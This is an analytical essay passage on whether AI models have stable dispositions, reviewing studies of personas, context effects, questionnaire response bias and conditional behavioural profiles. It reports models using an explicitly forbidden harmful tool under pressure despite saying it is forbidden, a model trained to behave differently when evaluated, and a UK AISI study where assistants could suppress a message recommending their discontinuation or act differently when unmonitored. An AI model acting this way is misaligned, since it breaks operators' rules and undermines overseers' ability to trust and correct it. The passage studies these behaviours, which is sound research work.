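A deployer can change an assistant's manner much more with a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a certain kind of character, than by rewording a question. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) paired each of five models with each of five such prompts (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate). The 25 pairs answered a range of prompts and also judged which of two replies was kinder, using written criteria they were not shown when answering. The method combines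 these verdicts into one score per pair, giving more weight to judges with higher scores of their own. The persona prompt accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the model for 21%. Chang and colleagues concluded that models have meaningful dispositions that persist across prompts.

Someone could equally conclude that anyone wanting to predict an assistant's kindness should ask about the prompt first. Both readings are reasonable because of how the variance is divided. The 21% is the share that comes from differences between the five models' average scores. The other 79% is the variation in each model's scores around its own average, which includes both the effect a persona has on all models alike and the different ways particular models respond to it.

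The published percentages fit two cases. In the first, each persona would shift every model's score by the same amount, so the corporate prompt, for example, would lower them all equally. The five models would then keep the same order under every persona. The trait would be perfectly stable in that sense, but the model's share would still be only 21%. In the second, the personas would have no common effect, and each model would respond in its own way. Knowing the models' order under one persona would then barely help predict their order under another, and the share would again be 21%.

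If someone assigned 25 scores at random to a table of five models by five personas, the models would still account for about 17% of the variance on average, because the averages of five scores are rarely exactly equal. The observed 21% is not much higher. The chance baseline would be lower if the personas strongly affect all the models in the same way, but we can't tell how much lower from the percentage alone. Such an effect seems likely when one prompt asks for empathy and the judges are looking for kindness.

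The model's share also depends on which personas the experimenters chose. If they had picked milder ones that moved each model's scores half as far, and the models' averages had stayed the same, the variance from personas would have fallen to a quarter of its value. The model's share would then have risen from 21% to about 52% with no change to the models' weights. Harsher personas would have reduced it. Any share of variance is specific to the models and conditions tested, and there is no standard set of personas.

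The persona experiment measured only kindness. In a separate check, Chang and colleagues kept the default prompts and changed the questions, scoring five models for kindness on three sets of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all three. Grok 4 was fourth on questions from Reddit but second on messages that volunteers wrote to an assistant, while GPT-4.1 fell from third to last. The order was only somewhat stable across the question sets, even though the persona didn't change.

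### Changing the task and the tools

The broadest evidence comes from AI agents, which use tools to work through tasks in many steps. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 trajectories, or step-by-step records of agents at work. They filtered these, limited how many came from any one combination, and analysed the remaining 27,803, which covered 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and returns the results).

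From each record they extracted 318 features, such as how often the agent plans straight after checking its work, or how often it writes "we". They estimated the average effect of each task and each harness on each feature and subtracted it. Then they applied three filters:

- **Stability within a task.** Two random halves of the records had to give similar results, with a reliability of at least 0.7. This left 179 features.
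- **Consistency across tasks.** Models that scored high on one task had to tend to score high on others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3. This left 118.
- **Differences between models.** At least 10% of the remaining variance had to lie between models, and not between different runs of the same model. This left 79.

This supports the trait view better than the other studies do, because the work varied from software engineering to web browsing to customer dialogue. But about a third of the features that were stable within a task failed the test across tasks.

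The 79 survivors mostly concern manner, and 48 of them concern word use. Zhao and colleagues group the whole set into six factors with names such as "planful", "talkative" and "responsible". These names are broader than what the factors measure. A "responsible" model, for example, is one that writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks". None of the six factors measures flattery, deception or refusal, so a model could have a very stable style without being stable in any of the ways people usually argue about.

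The factors that describe actions have a further weakness that the word counts do not share, because they depend on another language model's labels for the steps. When a person labelled 56 of the steps, their labels agreed poorly with the model's, with a kappa of 0.30 overall and 0.22 for planning. If the model wrongly labels a certain style of writing as planning, a stable style would show up as stable planning.

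Zhao and colleagues used existing runs of benchmark tasks and did not give one model several personas in the same task. Subtracting the average effect of a harness also removes only the effect it has on models in general. If a harness makes one model careless and another careful, that difference remains in the data.

### How much stability is enough

If a trait had to appear to the same degree in every situation, hardly any assistant would have one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would not meet that requirement, because it overpraised far more on moral reasoning than on chemistry, and few people would meet it either. Zhao and colleagues use a weaker requirement, that a model should roughly keep its rank relative to other models. The two requirements can give opposite answers, since an assistant might overpraise more than its rivals in every subject and still almost never do so in chemistry. The ranking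 is mainly what a school needs when choosing between assistants, but a school deciding whether to use one at all needs to know how often it will flatter pupils, which the ranking doesn't show.

Of these studies, only the one on agents sets thresholds for what counts as a trait, and these are largely conventional. The reliability of 0.7 is a traditional minimum in psychological testing. The 10% is a customary "medium" effect that also separated the more distinctive features from the many near zero. The correlation of 0.3 comes from research on people, whose consistency across situations rarely exceeds it. But the psychologist Walter Mischel, whom Zhao and colleagues cite for this threshold, used the same figure as a reason to doubt that people have broad traits at all.

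More data would not settle how consistent a disposition must be to count as built in. A larger experiment could show that a correlation is 0.31 rather than 0.29, but neither number marks a point at which a habit starts to come from the weights. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variance between models on the next task. That helps very little in predicting one model's behaviour on one task, though it may be enough to notice a difference between suppliers over thousands of conversations. The correlation needed depends on what someone wants to predict and how serious a mistake would be.

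Dispositions with rare triggers are the hardest case for the trait view. The model that Hua and colleagues trained to write type hints under evaluation shows no such tendency in ordinary use. The habit therefore fails the test of breadth and doesn't count as built in, although the experimenters put it there on purpose and the model carries it into every deployment. An advocate can accept this and say that "trait" describes ordinary conduct. But then the view can only be used to decide which dispositions deserve a general name, not which ones are intrinsic.

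The advocate might instead narrow the range of situations. The model may write type hints quite reliably across all evaluations, whatever the coding task, which looks like a stable trait of smaller scope. But if people can choose the range after seeing the results, almost any behaviour will pass, so they have to choose it beforehand. The school could do this by specifying its own pupils, the essays they write and the instructions it plans to give the tutor.

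## The view that apparent traits are products of the situation or the measurement

Situationists about AI systems doubt that these systems would show the broad traits people expect, even when tested in a carefully chosen range of situations. The name comes from a debate about human behaviour. In 1968 Walter Mischel argued that how people behave in one situation only weakly predicts how they behave in another, and about thirty years later the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used such findings to argue against ethical theories that rely on character.

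*Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) begins with an experiment by the psychologists Isen and Levin, who left a dime in the coin slot of a public telephone for some callers and not for others. An accomplice then dropped a folder of papers near each caller who left the phone. Of the 16 callers who had found a dime, 14 helped pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who had not. This is a problem for the idea of character because a compassionate person's help should not depend on finding a dime. Doris concludes that "people typically lack character", by which he means broad traits such as compassion or honesty. He accepts narrow "local" traits, such as a reliable tendency to help just after finding a dime.

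Some of this evidence now looks weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) reports that the dime study ran into replication problems, and that very few psychologists would still defend what the situationist movement claimed at its height. But the same form of argument applies to AI, where it is easier to test. Isen and Levin had to compare people who found a dime with different people who didn't, whereas an experimenter can test the same weights in every condition.

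### Changing what surrounds a choice

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, came close to repeating the dime experiment. They put short, morally irrelevant passages, such as descriptions of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. When one action was plainly right, unpleasant passages made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 percentage points less likely to choose it, on average. Compared with emotionally neutral passages, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by no more than about 9 points in any model, so most of the effect on Llama came from adding any text at all. Mood mattered much more when Gemma 3 4B judged other people's conduct. Unpleasant passages raised the probability of a "wrong" verdict by 48 points compared with no passage and by 53 points compared with a neutral one. Apart from GPT-4.1, the models in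 these text experiments were small, so the results may not generalise to leading assistants.

Nearly all deployments give the model a task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task while keeping the question the same. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In four conditions, they added a line before the question and another after it, telling the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a fifth, "neutral" condition, they gave the model only the question. The models reasoned briefly before choosing A or B, and the experiments produced more than 1.2 million such choices.

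One experiment asked the models to compare 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes", and two had factual answers, such as which has the higher life expectancy. For each model and question, Trhlik and colleagues compared the choices in every pair of contexts, which made 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 37% of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with 33 significant differences out of 60, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced 22 significant differences out of 60, rewording the questions produced 3 out of 30, and changing the randomness of its word choice produced 8 out of 150, which is about the chance rate. Researchers usually check only that a result survives rewording, so they would miss most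 of the effect of context.

A significant difference may still be small. Trhlik and colleagues also tracked the gap between the average ranks of countries in the Global North and the Global South. The gap changed between contexts by about 1.9 places on the questions of taste and 0.4 on the factual ones. But all five models shifted in the same pattern, favouring the South more when writing a video script and the North more when given the bare question. The bare question, which researchers call neutral, is therefore one more context, and here it gave results near one end of the range.

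The other experiment tested the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that models have coherent utilities. It used 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money, animals saved and threats to the AI itself, and fitted utilities separately in each context. The broad order of the outcomes was very similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Only 22% of the individual comparisons were significant.

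Exchange rates also changed with the context. An exchange rate is the ratio of two utilities, which is meant to show, for example, how much money a model treats as worth one life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The figure was 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

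The figure of 2.47 probably makes the instability look somewhat worse than it is. The highest of five noisy estimates will exceed the lowest even if nothing has changed, and the typical shift between two contexts was only 1.55-fold. Ratios are also unstable when one of the utilities is close to zero. Even so, anyone who quotes a single value that a model places on a human life should say what the model was writing at the time.

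It is less clear whose preferences these are. A video script has to be in the voice of the person who will read it out, so the model may be predicting what a video blogger would say. Trhlik and colleagues do not try to separate a change in the model's own preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. The distinction matters a good deal if a base model is like an author, as Marks and colleagues suggest, because an author who writes a callous character has not become callous. It matters less to the person who asked for the script, because the script is callous in either case.

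### Pressure and the names of tools

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested the actions of 12 models that are now well behind the leading ones. Each model worked as an agent on a simulated task in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the control of AI systems. It had two tools that could finish the task, a safe one and one that the instructions explicitly forbade and described as harmful, with details of the harm. The experimenters made the safe tool fail every time and sent up to twelve increasingly urgent messages about matters such as deadlines, financial losses and the agent's possible replacement. In a further condition, they gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but left the warning in place. For example, "use_fake_data" became "use_synthetic_data" (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025, *Crumbling Under Pressure*).

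The table shows how often four of the models, and all 12 on average, used the forbidden tool.

| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure and a harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Some of the rise under pressure may come from extra opportunities for misuse, or from repeated failures of the safe tool. A run without pressure lasted at most 12 turns, while a run with pressure could last 156, and a single use of the forbidden tool at any point counted as misuse. The effect of the name is easier to interpret because both naming conditions followed the same procedure. It is also the closest parallel here to the dime, since the tool's function and the warning the model had read stayed the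 same. When asked whether the forbidden tool was allowed, the models answered "no" over 99% of the time on average, so their answers, as with impulsiveness, poorly predicted what they did.

But the same table is hard for a strict situationist to explain. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash started at almost the same rate of misuse, and under the same kinds of pressure one reached 12% and the other 78%. If the situation alone produced the misuse, their rates should have stayed close. Doris advises that we are often safest predicting that a person will do what most others would do in that situation, but this method would have worked badly for these agents.

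### Traits produced by the questionnaire

The tests discussed so far detected something, even if it changed with the context. A more radical doubt is that a test result may reflect only a habit of answering in a certain way, rather than a trait. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compared the answers of 56 models and 20,993 people to a standard 300-item personality questionnaire.

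Personality questionnaires usually ask people how well a statement describes them, on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone may choose a high number because the statement is true, or because they tend to choose high numbers whatever the statement says. Meyer and colleagues call the latter a response bias, and they write each answer x as a sum:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, b is the bias and ε is noise. The keying, k, is +1 for a forward item, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse item, where agreement indicates less. A higher trait level therefore raises answers to forward items and lowers answers to reverse items, while the bias shifts both in the same direction.

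Two of the items for neuroticism are "I worry about things" (forward) and "I keep my cool" (reverse). Ignoring noise, a mildly neurotic model with no bias (θ = 4, b = 0) answers 3 + (4 − 3) = 4 to the worry item and 3 − (4 − 3) = 2 to the other. A model that is neutral on neuroticism but biased toward high numbers (θ = 3, b = 1) answers 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 to the worry item and 3 − 0 + 1 = 4 to the other. Both models would therefore score 4 on a questionnaire made up only of worry items and appear equally neurotic.

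We can tell the models apart by using both items. To estimate the trait, we add half the difference between the forward and reverse answers to the midpoint, which gives 3 + (4 − 2)/2 = 4 for the neurotic model and 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3 for the other. To estimate the bias, we subtract the midpoint from the average of the two answers, which gives (4 + 2)/2 − 3 = 0 for the neurotic model and (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = 1 for the other.

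The same reasoning works for a whole group. The correlation between the two averages will be negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those who score high on the worry items will score low on the reverse items, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among the models. Under the equation above, the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + correlation)/2, so it was 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five personality traits in the questionnaire, bias accounted for 9 to 16% of the variation between people and 81 to 90% between models.

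These percentages describe differences between models, not how much of a trait any one model has. If all 56 models were extremely calm, calmness would contribute nothing to the differences between them, and the bias share would be high even though every model had the trait. That does not seem to have happened, because the models' estimated traits clustered near the midpoint.

The mix of models matters more. Of the 56 models in the panel, 46 were open models with between 1 and 70 billion weights, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. Five of the 56 gave the same number to every item, but leaving them out lowers the bias share only slightly, to between about 78 and 87%. The proprietary models were less biased as a group. Their typical bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly twice as large on openness and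 extraversion. The headline percentages therefore mainly describe smaller open models, and the assistants most people use appear less biased, though they still show some bias.

A bias makes a scale's forward items agree with one another just as a trait would, so high reliability, which researchers often take as a good sign, doesn't show that the scale measures a trait. Meyer and colleagues checked this on 29 instruments, including gambling tasks in which a model might prefer whichever option was labelled "B". The models' answers to different items had an average correlation of 0.61 on instruments with few or no reverse items, and about zero on balanced instruments. A researcher could therefore make a model look bold or timid by choosing which items to include.

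The source of the bias is unknown. If training had made models say yes to please people, they should all lean the same way, but some lean towards high numbers and others towards low ones. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) similarly reports that some models strongly favour "yes" on yes-or-no questions and others favour "no". Meyer and colleagues also found that a given model's bias is fairly steady across similar instruments. On the internal-basis view, the bias may be an intrinsic disposition, though not neuroticism, because a copy of the weights would have the same bias.

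Answers can be unstable even when a questionnaire includes reverse items. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave 25 open models questionnaires with some reverse items, using 250 different question orders and keeping each model's earlier answers in the conversation. Larger models were more consistent, but even for those with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Letting models reason before answering usually made their answers less stable.

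Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. That seems too strong. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other has a standard deviation of 0.3, and plenty of people would vary that much if they took the same questionnaire 250 times. Reordering the questions also changes what the model has said about itself before it reaches a given question, so context causes part of the variation. Variation of this size would be a problem for a study that ranked models by differences of a tenth of a point.

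### What each argument leaves standing

A single result can hardly show both that a behaviour depends on context and that the instrument measured nothing. Experimenters can show that a preference changes between a school essay and a video script only if their test can detect preferences. If a questionnaire score is nearly all response bias, a change in that score between contexts is no evidence that the trait depends on context. Trhlik and colleagues presented every pair of options in both orders, and in the main analysis of the country questions they kept only the roughly 80% of choices that were the same both ways. A bias towards the option labelled A therefore cannot explain what they found. The critique by Meyer and colleagues also does not simply carry over to the utilities reported by Mazeika and colleagues, who used both orders too.

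Context-dependence is compatible with a basis in the weights and with Doris's local traits. The flattering assistant may praise weak essays in the chat product consistently enough for someone to rely on the pattern. But context-dependence rules out a general description that omits the context, and the assumption that a reassuring test in one setting covers the others.

The measurement argument removes evidence that models have personality traits, but it does not show that they have none. Meyer and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that models lack dispositions altogether. An advocate of the trait view can reply that a poor questionnaire does not show that a disposition is absent, particularly when it contains items such as "I like to go to parties", which make little sense for a system without a body. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan defended human character in a similar way.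 In *Errors about errors* (2002), he accepted the situationists' data but argued that the experimental situations were inadequate tests of anyone's traits.

I think this reply works, but it only leaves the advocate not knowing whether the model has the trait. Anyone who called a model neurotic because of an unbalanced questionnaire has lost their reason for saying so. The advocate also can't put all the blame on items about parties. Tosato and colleagues rewrote their questionnaires to suit language models, turning "Is depressed, blue" into "Focuses on negative aspects", and the answers varied about as much as before. The gambling tasks had no such items, and consistency collapsed there too once the options were balanced. A better defence is to cite tests that remove the bias before looking for differences, such as Kriegmair and Wulff's test using word ratings.

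Flattery complicates the distinction between trait and bias. A tendency to give the favourable answer whatever the content ruins a test of neuroticism, but it is also most of what people mean by flattery. Suppose a school asks an AI assistant to mark weak and strong essays from 1 to 5, with 5 as the best mark, and nearly all of them get a 5. The assistant may be flattering the pupils, or it may just favour high numbers. The school can find out by having it mark the same essays again with 1 as the best mark. The weak essays would then get 1s if the assistant is flattering the pupils, but would still get 5s if it favours high numbers.

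## The view that a disposition is a stable pattern of responses to situations

Situationists showed that behaviour varies a good deal with the situation, but the variation may be regular. Suppose the flattering assistant praises weak essays and faults weak code this week, and does the same next week with different essays and different code. Anyone who knows the pattern can predict what it will do in either product. On the conditional-profile view, this pattern is the built-in disposition. Psychologists developed the idea in reply to situationism about people. One of them was Walter Mischel, whose 1968 work had done much to start the dispute.

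### If-then signatures

*A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) draws on a study of children aged 7 to 13 at a residential summer camp. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. They recorded how the child behaved when a peer teased or provoked them or made a friendly approach, and when an adult praised them, warned them or gave them a time out.

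Nearly everyone is more aggressive when teased than when praised, so the researchers expressed each child's behaviour in each situation as a distance above or below the camp's average for that situation. These distances formed the child's profile. The researchers made two profiles for each child from separate sets of episodes and correlated them. If a child's personality were only a general level of aggressiveness plus noise, the ups and downs in one profile would be unrelated to those in the other, and the correlations would average zero.

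The average correlation was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when a peer made a friendly approach. Another was at their most aggressive when a peer approached in a friendly way, and was not particularly aggressive when warned. Mischel and Shoda call these "if this situation, then that behaviour" patterns behavioural signatures. An average over all five situations would hide when each child tends to be aggressive.

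These correlations are moderate at best, and the one for friendly talk is weak. They show that signatures were present in the group, not that every child had one for every kind of behaviour. When the researchers compared only the three unpleasant situations, the patterns for verbal aggression and compliance were still stable, but the correlation for whining fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

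How the researchers described the situations also matters. Earlier studies had described them by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodwork, and a pattern described in those terms is of little use outside the camp. The camp researchers instead asked children and staff to describe individual campers, and noted the conditions they mentioned, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The conditions repeatedly included whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether it was with an adult or another child. Researchers can use a pattern described by such features to predict how a child will behave in a playground where nobody has observed them. For an AI system, "the chat product" is a label like "woodwork", and someone still has to find out which features of the chat product bring out the praise.

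Fleeson, in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), offers a different reconciliation. In his studies, people rated their current behaviour on traits such as extraversion and agreeableness several times a day for a few weeks. A typical person's ratings varied more from one occasion to the next than people's averages differed from one another. Yet people's averages in one week correlated at about 0.9 with their averages in another. Fleeson therefore treats a trait as a distribution of behaviour with a stable centre. He concludes that situationists are right about how people behave at a single moment, while trait theorists are right about how they behave over long periods.

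A distribution records how often someone behaves in a certain way, but not in which situations. Suppose one assistant overpraises 80% of weak drafts in chat and 20% in code review, while another does the reverse. If chat and code review receive the same number of weak drafts, the two assistants have the same distribution but opposite signatures. The distribution is enough for a company that wants to know the total amount of flattery in a year, but the school needs the signature because it shows where the flattery occurs.

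Variation across settings is not enough to show that a signature exists. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave language-model agents personality prompts, such as an instruction to be highly extraverted, and placed them in small talk, a dispute over a refund, a discussion about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with someone in distress. Agents told to be high or low in a trait differed more in the small talk and the artwork discussion than in the other two settings. Han and colleagues suggest that this may be human-like flexibility rather than inconsistency, but the results fit both descriptions. Choosing between them would require checking, as the camp researchers did, whether the same pattern of variation recurs in new conversations.

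### Dispositions as functions of context

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, give the AI version of the view its clearest form. They identify a disposition with a function:

p(v | π, θ)

Here v stands for the behaviour, such as overpraising a draft, π for the properties of the context that affect it, and θ for the relevant properties of the system. The expression means the probability of the behaviour given that context and system. To measure a disposition, a tester keeps the system fixed, varies the context, and records how the probability changes. The disposition is the whole curve, which no single point or average can replace. Similarly, an engineer describes how fragile a glass is by finding how much force it takes to break it.

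Capabilities and propensities both have this form. A capability varies with the difficulty of the task. The chance of a correct sum, for example, falls as the numbers get longer. A propensity varies with incentives in a broad sense, such as whether the user seems vulnerable, whether a refusal would disappoint them, or whether anybody appears to be monitoring the conversation. This distinction helps explain flattery, since an assistant may praise a student's faulty proof because it cannot find the mistake or because the student sounds hopeful. The problem was one of capability if the praise disappears when the mistake is made more obvious, and one of propensity if it disappears when the student sounds indifferent.

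Voudouris and colleagues describe measurement in three steps, which begin once the tester has decided exactly which system to test. In the first step, the tester proposes which properties of the context cause the behaviour to vary. For the flattering assistant, a reasonable guess is how personally invested the user is in the work.

The tester then finds a way to measure that property without looking at the system's behaviour. For example, people could read users' messages before the assistant replies and rate from 0 to 10 how invested each user seems. Otherwise, the tester might call users "invested" whenever the assistant overpraised them, and the claim that it flatters invested users would be true by definition.

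Finally, the tester varies the property and measures how the behaviour changes. For example, the tester could submit the same weak draft with messages at every level of investment and collect many replies at each level. Suppose the assistant overpraises about 20% of the time up to level 6, and the rate then climbs to 80% at level 10. The school can rate its pupils' messages on the same scale and predict how often a tutoring product that does not yet exist would overpraise them.

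An average over a mixed set of prompts does not support such a prediction. Voudouris and colleagues compare it to measuring the temperature of tea by dipping in eight crude indicators, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, and reporting that the tea is "62.5%" because five of them reacted. But the curve's usefulness depends on how well we have guessed which features matter. If the assistant responds to some other feature that usually accompanies investment, the prediction for the school could be badly wrong. Voudouris and colleagues accept that nobody yet has a mature theory of which features matter for AI systems.

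Their function, p(v | π, θ), does not subtract a group average as the camp researchers did, and this affects what counts as built in. Suppose every assistant on the market flatters essay writers and is blunt with engineers. If we subtract the market average, each assistant's profile is flat and none has a signature, whereas the function keeps the pattern. Voudouris and colleagues insist that a measurement of one system's disposition must not depend on which other systems the tester included. For the present question this seems right, because an assistant's flattery is just as much its own when competitors begin to flatter too. Subtracting the average is still useful to someone choosing between suppliers.

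Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put a similar idea into practice. They point out that with propensities, unlike capabilities, there can be too much as well as too little. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A very cautious system takes the first and a reckless one takes the third. Their formula for the probability of success is therefore shaped like a hill:

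P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

In this formula, θ is the system's level of risk aversion, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the question, a sets how steep the sides are, and A scales the peak to 1. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A language model set the limits for each question by applying written rubrics, so the limits did not depend on how the tested systems performed.

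Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models from six families towards one extreme or the other. Estimates of θ from one benchmark then predicted the models' behaviour on tasks not used in the estimate. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a further test, in which they compared a statistical predictor given only how demanding each task was on 18 scales with one also given the estimated propensities. The second predicted better. This is good evidence that the method can detect a leaning and use it to predict behaviour on new tasks. It is weaker evidence about leanings that come from the weights, because here the prompts produced the leanings.

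### Two models with the same average

Suppose model A overpraises weak drafts 80% of the time in chat and 20% of the time in code review, while model B does so 50% of the time in both. If the two settings are weighted equally, both models average 50%, so telling them apart requires measuring the whole pattern.

| | Chat | Code review | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
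| Average | 65% | 35% | 50% |

The overall average is 50. Model A's two rates are each 30 points from it and model B's two rates equal it, so the squared distances are 900, 900, 0 and 0, and the variance is their average, 450. We can divide this variance into three parts.

The two models have the same average, so the model alone accounts for 0% of the variance. The averages for chat and code review are each 15 points from 50, so context contributes 15² = 225, or 50% of the variance. If context were the only influence, both models would overpraise 65% of the time in chat and 35% in code review. Every actual rate is 15 points away from that prediction, with A above it in chat and below it in code review, and B the other way round. These differences contribute another 225, so the remaining 50% is the interaction effect, the part that comes from particular models responding differently to particular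 contexts.

A flatters much more than B in chat and much less in code review, so someone who saw only the 0% might wrongly conclude that it makes no difference which model the school buys.

Now suppose the tester samples only chat. The rates are 80% and 50%, and the model's share is 100% because the context never changes. The share is also 100% if the tester samples only code review, but the order of the models is reversed. If nine-tenths of the sample comes from chat and the rest from code review, the model's share is 47%, even though neither model has changed in any of these cases.

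*Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) makes a related point about simulated populations. When stable differences between individuals account for little of the variance, people may all be reacting to each situation in the same way, or each in their own way. The paper therefore measures the interaction between individual and situation separately. This takes several observations of each individual in each situation, because otherwise chance variation looks like interaction.

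The biologist Richard Lewontin made the general argument in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), during a dispute about how far genes explain differences in IQ. He imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man only prepares the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out how much of the wall each built by comparing the amounts of mortar and brick. An assistant's reply depends on both the weights and the prompt, as the wall depends on both the mortar and the bricks, so it makes no sense to say that 60% of a compliment came from the weights.

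Researchers usually respond by dividing up the variation instead of the behaviour, as in the example above. Lewontin objects that this answers a different question. The shares hold only for one particular mixture of genes and environments, and they do not show what would happen if someone intervened. In the example, the model's share is 0%, yet the variance would double from 450 to 900 if the company used only model A and fall to zero if it used only model B.

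A large share also does not mean that a behaviour is hard to change. Lewontin notes that a trait can be entirely heritable in a population and still respond to a simple change in the environment. Similarly, a new system prompt might stop the flattery even if the model's share is 100% in chat.

Lewontin wanted scientists to study the norm of reaction, which gives the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. With the system in place of the genotype, the norm of reaction is very close to p(v | π, θ). He plots real data on the survival of fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures, and many of the curves cross, as the rates for models A and B do.

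Lewontin makes one exception, which is that the mixture of environments doesn't matter if the gap between two genotypes is the same in every environment. If model B's rates had been 50% in chat and 0% in code review, with A's at 80% and 30%, the gap would have been 30 points in both contexts, and a test in chat alone would have measured it correctly. But a tester can find out that the gap is constant only by trying several contexts.

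He goes too far in saying that the simple analysis of variance has "no use at all". The share of variance attributed to the model indicates how well someone who knows only which model is running could predict its behaviour, as long as the mixture of contexts stays the same. But AI researchers need the analysis less than human geneticists do, because geneticists cannot raise the same person in several environments, whereas anyone with a copy of a model's weights can test the model in every context of interest and publish a table showing how often the behaviour occurs in each.

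### What makes agents act against instructions

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, mapped models' responses to context on a much larger scale. They studied "unsanctioned" behaviour, in which a model acts on its own in a way that breaks norms or goes against what people intended. They built 11 simulated work settings. In one, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive has the chance to suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the AI. They ran 23 models 628,653 times in total. The newest models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are now well behind the leading models.

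In each setting they varied up to 12 factors independently. Six were "strategic", meaning that they would matter to an agent pursuing a goal:

- whether the AI has a stated goal
- whether people's goals conflict with it
- whether the AI faces replacement or restriction
- whether someone will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
- whether its reasoning is private

The other six were instructions to avoid misaligned actions, instructions about acting independently, instructions about how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label on the reasoning section.

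Järviniemi and colleagues estimated how much each factor multiplies the odds of unsanctioned behaviour. A factor that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to 50%. To compare the two groups of factors, they measured how much the strategic ones improved the statistical model's fit, on their own and when added after the others. They averaged the two improvements and divided by the improvement from all 12 factors together. The strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the explained change in behaviour. For most of the 17 models with enough data, their share was between 30% and 70%.

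Lewontin's argument applies to this figure too. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, describes the split as "somewhat arbitrary" because a different choice of factors might have produced a different one. The effects of individual factors are more informative. Giving the AI a goal, or introducing a conflict with people's goals, changed behaviour in the predicted direction in 92% of the cases where the effect was large. These cases came from separate analyses of each model in each setting, so the pattern recurs across contexts, as the conditional-profile view requires.

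Other factors affected models differently. Extra irrelevant material made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's misbehave less, and had almost no effect on Google's. An average over all the models would hide most of these differences.

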